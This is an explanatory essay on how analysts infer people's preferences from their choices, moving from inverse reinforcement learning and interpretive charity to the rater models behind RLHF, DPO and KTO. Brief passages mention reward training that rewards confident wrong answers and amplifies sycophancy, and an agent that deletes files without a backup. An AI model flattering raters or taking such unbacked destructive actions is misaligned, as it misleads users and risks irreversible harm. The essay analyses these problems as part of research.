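Reddy and colleagues needed several landing sites because a player's behaviour on a single task has too many possible explanations. A player who always aims for the same site may believe that every button leads straight there. In some simulations, they also assumed that beliefs stay close to the truth. When they tried to infer beliefs and rewards together in a simulation, the results were much worse than when they first learned the beliefs from known tasks. Their method also assumes that beliefs don't change, which is reasonable for people who have practised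 but not for beginners.

### People who are still learning

When the person being studied is a beginner, an analyst can use the weaker of the two assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero. It is then enough to predict that whatever the person chose last is best.

For example, suppose someone spends 100 evenings finding out which films they like, and each evening is worth between 0 and 1 to them. If they lose 20 in total compared with watching the best genre every time, an analyst who always recommends the genre they watched most recently loses at most 21. The extra 1 is for the first evening, when the analyst hasn't seen them choose yet. This result doesn't require any theory of how the person learns, but it only guarantees that the analyst does about as well as the person.

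The stronger assumption is that choices settle into the noisily rational pattern. The error in the estimated rewards then comes from the limited number of choices and from the person's early misjudgements. Both sources of error shrink with time, but the analyst has to know the noise level λ and assume that the person eventually judges every option correctly.

Neither assumption fits a lasting bias. If the office worker's true cost of delay is 5.2 and the worker keeps putting off eight forms out of ten, the average loss stays at nearly 1 per form. An analyst who assumed this loss shrinks to zero would conclude that the worker likes to put forms off.

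### Limits on how badly people choose

The method of Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied foresight) works even if people keep making mistakes, because it assumes only an upper limit on each person's average loss. The limit of 0.5 per form tried earlier rules out the procrastinator's cost of delay, 5.2. A limit of 1 allows it, but also allows any other cost from −1 to 5.25, so the worker might even enjoy doing forms late.

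Data from a second worker can narrow this range. Suppose a colleague does nine out of ten forms immediately, has the same costs, and also loses at most 1 per form. The colleague's choices exclude values below about 2.9, leaving a range of 2.9 to 5.25. The analyst still can't tell whether to send a reminder, but can rule out the possibility that late forms are enjoyable.

Kim and colleagues proved that this can work even if nobody in the group chooses well, as long as the group together reveals enough. In a simulation with 20 hidden shortcuts, each person knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the highest score possible under the inferred rewards. With 20 people, this shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04, while a noisily rational model's stayed at about 0.55. They also trained a language model to score answers, using five simulated people who each knew how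 to use one arithmetic tool. It scored the correct answer above one with at most one error 75% of the time. The noisily rational model averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing, because it rewarded common mistakes.

The analyst still needs a basis for setting the limits, but a person's loss depends on the very wants the analyst is trying to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. That seems sensible if there is something to check against, such as correct arithmetic. In the office worker's case, checking against past behaviour could never show that a limit of 0.5 was too strict.

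### Regret as evidence

Most people would ask the worker. If the worker says at the end of the month "I wish I'd done these straight away", Armstrong suggests treating this regret, in the everyday sense, as evidence of what the worker wants. Armstrong sees normative assumptions like this one as part of the definition of a person's reward function, and they can't be right or wrong as a matter of observation. We can only judge whether they give a good definition.

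The assumption that some of the worker's statements are true does not exclude every unwanted explanation. The worker might still want the forms done at once, want to hide this, and lie so badly that the truth comes out. But if the worker also goes to some trouble to finish the next batch early, this explanation has to become more complicated, and a preference for simple explanations can exclude it. That preference was no use when the analyst assumed nothing about the worker, but the assumption makes it useful.

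It is hard to know which statements of regret to count. People express regret to be polite, and some people regret whatever they choose. One could ask the worker which regrets were sincere and assume the answers are true, but this only moves the assumption to another set of statements. A machine built only to prevent regret might also do so in the wrong way, for instance by hiding from the worker what happened because a form was late.

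### Interpretive charity

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter can't work out one without assuming something about the other. In 1973 Donald Davidson argued that the interpreter has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, which is usually called the principle of charity. He defended it without surveying speakers, arguing that if we couldn't interpret a creature this way, we would have no reason to say it had beliefs at all.

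In 1974, David Lewis made the assumptions more explicit. In his version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. Another is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life.

We need both principles to narrow down why the man always takes the cake. The requirement of good reasons excludes the anti-greedy explanation, in which he wants anything except what he does, and the indifferent one, in which he wants nothing. But it favours the greedy explanation, in which he wants to do everything he does, including missing his train. We reject that explanation because people like us don't want to miss their trains, which is an assumption about wants, not rationality. Even together,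 the two principles don't settle whether he loves cake or lacks willpower, because both are common among people like us.

Lewis wrote that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but really different solutions would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann proved something of this kind for the case where behaviour and simplicity are the only constraints. A follower of Lewis could accept their theorem and take it as a reason to look for more constraints.

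Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of prediction based on charity. One works out what something ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on that basis. Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change from a quarter. The boy has clearly made a mistake, but he might have misread the coins, forgotten the price or subtracted badly. Dennett doubts that there must be a fact about exactly which false belief the boy had. If Dennett is right, some divisions between wants and errors are matters of convenience, and there may be no true division for an analyst to find.

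Starting the planner near optimal is a numerical form of charity, and in Shah and colleagues' simulations it raised the share of reward from 3% to 86%. But their simulated people were close to optimal, and an analyst can't use charity to find out how close a real person is.

### Inconsistent choosers in welfare economics

Economists need to know what is good for people to judge taxes, pensions and much else, and they traditionally inferred this from what people choose. This method fails if the man in the canteen orders salad a day ahead but takes cake at the counter.

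In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for a person without a theory of what goes on in people's heads. One option counts as better than another for a person if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For example, if a bidder will pay up to £2 for chocolate after hearing a low number and up to £4 after hearing a high one, the chocolate is worth at least £2 and at most £4 to them. The criterion doesn't settle whether it is worth any price in between. It doesn't rank the cake and the salad either, because the man sometimes chooses each.

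To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these pedestrians want to be hit. Evidence about attention and memory can show that someone misunderstood their options. But a brain scan couldn't establish whether a choice made at the counter, in full view of the cake, should also count as a misunderstanding.

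Other economists prefer to start with a model of how people choose, estimate the preferences in it, and judge policies by those preferences. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argue for this approach. A commuter who has never noticed the new bus always takes the train, so a criterion based only on choices ranks the train above the bus. A model of limited attention allows that the commuter might prefer the bus. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the commuter misunderstood the options, but an economist needs some model of attention to know when to say so. The model-based approach gives more answers, but economists risk being confident in wrong ones. For example, an analyst using it can arrive at a cost of delay of 2.6 or 5.2 for the same office worker.

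Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that both approaches can take for granted consistent underlying preferences that nobody has shown to exist. Economists who correct people's choices for error often picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they ask what would happen if we removed the faults. Suppose the man in the canteen had perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, but still had his own feelings. He might still want cake when it is at the front of the counter and salad when it isn't. This change needn't involve any false belief or bad reasoning, so correcting his errors wouldn't necessarily produce a single consistent preference.

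This seems right about the cake, but less so about the visitors who look the wrong way. They have a stable aim, to cross the road alive, and their habit clearly defeats it. Psychological evidence can help an analyst find such aims where they exist, but even a better planner can't recover a preference that was never there. For cases where people have no such preference, Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then choose. A canteen that followed this proposal would offer both dishes, but the staff would still have to decide which one to put at the front.

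## The model of choice behind training on human comparisons

A language model that only learns to predict text will learn people's mistakes along with their knowledge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should have information about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Developers therefore also ask people which answers they prefer, and train the model to write more answers like those. They infer what people want from what people choose, so they too need a model of how people choose.

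### From comparisons to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices.
4. The language model learns by trial and error to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

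The human model enters at step 3. A rater's choice contains no scores, so developers have to assume how scores lead to choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score, or reward, of an answer. This is the noisily rational formula for two options, with λ at 1. If three raters in four prefer A, for example, its lead must be ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody has to give an answer a mark out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as still the most common way to train a reward model.

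In step 4, the best policy π has the same form as that of the Diplomacy planner that stayed near human habits:

π(A) ∝ π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight on staying close to it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and 60% of raters prefer A. A's lead is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the trained model is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to write A as B. So a modest majority among raters can become a near certainty in the model's answers.

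### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward:

r(A) = β ln [π(A)/π₀(A)] + β ln Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract B's reward from A's:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln [π(B)/π₀(B)]

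Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each rater's choice in terms of the language model alone. Developers can then adjust the language model directly until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which merges steps 3 and 4. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as the longer procedure.

Direct preference optimisation drops the separate network but keeps the assumption about raters. In the example with a 60% majority, it also produces a model that is 58 times as likely to write A.

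### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry formula is a rather specific human model. As developers normally use it, it includes these assumptions:

- All raters value answers on the same scale.
- The amount of noise in a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.
- Raters can see everything that matters about an answer.
- When raters compare sequences of actions, they judge the results and ignore whether the decisions were sensible.

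Under the assumption about noise, if three in four raters prefer A to B and three in four prefer B to C, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so nine in ten should prefer A to C. Real preferences can instead be circular, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different features deciding different comparisons. A rater who picks the shorter answer unless the other is clearly more accurate might prefer A to B and B to C because the first of each pair is shorter, but C to A because C is clearly more accurate.

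*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example where such a misfit reverses a conclusion. Two of four answers share a trait, and the comparisons favour that trait when we average the log-odds, but the answers with the trait get lower fitted rewards on average. The example is contrived, since the average log-odds favour the trait only because of one very lopsided pair. But collecting more comparisons would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

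Raters who can't see what matters are probably a more common problem. The formula allows for random slips, which average out, but not for mistakes that most raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If 70% of raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the formula scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher, and more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which answer won but not which qualities decided it. So, as with the man who always takes the cake, the data don't show why the raters chose as they did. They may like confidence or may have been misled by it.

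### Raters who want different things

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard model treats all raters as if they shared one set of preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Suppose there are two kinds of rater, and each rater always picks the answer they value more:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
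| 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| All, on average | 0.6 | 0.94 | A, by 60 to 40 |

B is much better on average, because the majority would lose only 0.1 if the model wrote B, while the minority would lose 1 if it wrote A. But the comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B.

No other way of fitting the same data could reliably avoid this. If the majority had valued B at 0, each rater would still have made the same choice, but A would have had the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

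Mistakes by the raters can help. Suppose each rater is noisily rational, with λ at 1. The majority picks A only 52% of the time, because they value the two answers almost equally, and the minority picks it 27% of the time. Overall, A wins 42% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. A gets the higher reward only if λ is above about 16, when the majority picks A at least five times out of six. The errors contain information about how strongly people prefer one answer, and very consistent raters make too few errors to provide it.

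*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem that fits this pattern. It concerns distortion, the best possible average value divided by the average value people actually get, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. In the table, this ratio is 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6. Without the penalty for drifting, the distortion of Bradley-Terry training grows at least in proportion to λ. Many developers also replace the raters' split with a majority vote before training, which turns 60 to 40 into a unanimous win for A and discards the information in the errors.

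### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model *hidden context*, such as who the rater is or what instructions the rater was following. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

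They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the pool. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score:

1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual average. If the prediction were too low, raising the answer's reward would improve the fit.
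2. The predicted average rises with the answer's reward.
3. So answers that win more often on average get higher rewards.

The result therefore depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose we add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A beats both versions 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, so its count is 0.7. B now gets the highest reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B is the better answer on average here, but a worse copy of A would have raised A's count in the same way. Language models produce many near-copies, and how many of these the raters see depends on how developers sample answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

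Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the majority falsely says the paraphrase is better than B, B's count drops to 0.4 and the paraphrase's rises to 0.5, so A wins again.

A real reward model has further problems because its scores for different answers are linked. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple kind of reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

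Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every answer, the rewards rank answers by average value. They also point out that average value is not always the right goal, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

They tested their ideas on a public data set in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the pairs had no information about which standard a rater was using. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model on all the pairs to predict a range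 of values for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the 25% figure to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only about two percentage points. The method didn't require labels showing which standard the raters had used. The researchers tested only how the model scored answers, not a chatbot trained on those scores.

Collecting more information from raters could help too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that identifying the types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues describe other models in which two comparisons from the same person are enough. They add that response times can show how strongly people feel. The majority in the table would presumably hesitate, while the minority would answer at once. Other researchers fit a separate noise level or reward model to each rater or group.

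Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't assume a single scale. It treats training as a zero-sum game between policies and looks for a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. This allows for circular preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that no method using this kind of data can guarantee a better worst case, while RLHF's worst case can be arbitrarily bad if developers don't draw the two answers in each pair independently. But Nash learning still chooses A in the table, with or without the paraphrase, because it has no more information about how much people care.

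### Judging results or decisions

Raters sometimes compare short clips of a robot or a game character. Most researchers apply the Bradley-Terry formula to such clips by adding up the rewards within each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge clips this way. In one of their examples, the first clip ends before a speeding car hits a wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second includes any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

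They proposed that people judge clips by *regret*, which here means how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. If nothing is left to chance,

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the total reward available from a state onwards if every later decision is the best one. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is 10 steps away, so V(start) is −10. Two steps towards the goal have a summed reward of −2 and leave V(end) at −8, so the regret is 0. Two steps away from it also have a summed reward of −2 but leave V(end) at −12, so the regret is 4. If people judge by summed reward, they should be indifferent between the clips. If they judge by regret, with the same logistic formula, they should prefer the first 98% of the time.

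When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures how much worse each decision is than the best one given the odds, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with people recruited online, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for most moves. After learning these rewards, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

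| Model of the choices | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The gap is real but modest, since these errors are roughly what a model would score by giving each person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57% respectively. The choice of model mattered more when the researchers inferred rewards from the preferences. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With enough data both did well, but the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

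Preferences based on summed reward can also fail to identify the best policy. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, a reward of −1 becomes +1. Clips of the same length still differ by the same amount, so the model predicts the same preferences, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret would always identify the best policies. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers analysts who assume summed reward when people really judge by regret. These analysts learn a measure of how good each decision was and mistake it for the reward.

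This matters less for a chatbot that gives a single answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that treating each answer as a single decision mostly removes the difference between the models. The difference returns when raters compare long sequences of actions. If an AI agent deletes files without a backup and no harm results, it may finish sooner than a careful agent. A rater could reasonably prefer either agent's record, depending on whether they judge the result or the decision.

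### Losses based on prospect theory

Psychologists have more detailed models of choice than the logistic formula. In prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. In experiments with money, the typical person valued a gain of z at z^0.88 and a loss of z at −2.25 × z^0.88. A $10 gain is then valued at about 7.6, and a $10 loss at about −17.

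*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to training language models. The paper defines a class of "human-aware losses", a loss being the quantity that training minimises. In these losses, an answer's value depends on how its implied reward compares with a reference point. Direct preference optimisation qualifies, with the rejected answer as the reference point. The paper's own method, also called KTO, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer. Its reference point is roughly the model's average drift from its starting policy, and two weights set how much good and bad answers count.

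KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40% to 53.5%.

The results don't support the conclusion that people judge text as prospect theory predicts. By default, KTO gives good and bad answers equal weight, so it leaves out the greater weight that prospect theory puts on losses. When Ethayarajh and colleagues counted bad answers twice as much as good ones, close to the 2.25 from the money experiments, the mathematics score fell to 47% and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They generally recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones, or up to 1.5 times as much.

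Most of the evidence also comes from benchmarks and from GPT-4's judgements of the answers, which test the trained model rather than a theory of how raters choose. The method may work for other reasons. For example, it largely ignores answers that are very hard for the model to fit, some of which raters will have labelled wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

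A model's values may depend more on the starting model than on the training method. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, then estimated how each model balanced being informative against being kind. The starting model seemed to affect this balance more than the feedback or the method did.

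### Fitting raters to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the opposite approach, trying to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. They used the delivery game again, with about 40 people in each group when they displayed the summed reward or regret of each path, and 9 or 10 in each group for the other methods. Each group's answers either did or did not move significantly closer to the intended model:

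| What the researchers did | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each path | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work it out | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | Yes, slightly | No |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on summed reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with chance events, they asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. This last wording unintentionally moved the answers significantly towards regret.

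Better-fitting answers usually led to better inferred rewards, but not always. People trained to judge by summed reward gave answers that fitted that model much better than untrained people's did, but the rewards inferred from their answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the formula recovers what raters want.

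The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable description of the delivery game, because they had taught everyone the rewards and could check the results against them. But someone comparing two chatbot answers has no such list of rewards. If "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer shows better judgement?" produce different winners, the developer has to decide which question to ask, and can't do so from the raters' choices alone. That decision is a normative assumption, like deciding which of the office worker's regrets to believe. If the rater had no settled preference beforehand, the question may help create one.

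Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating raters' judgements as survey measurements, which depend partly on how the questions are worded and what people think the survey is for. They cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A developer who trains raters to follow the Bradley-Terry formula may get more useful data. But the formula's good fit to those raters is then evidence that the training worked, and is little evidence of how other people choose.
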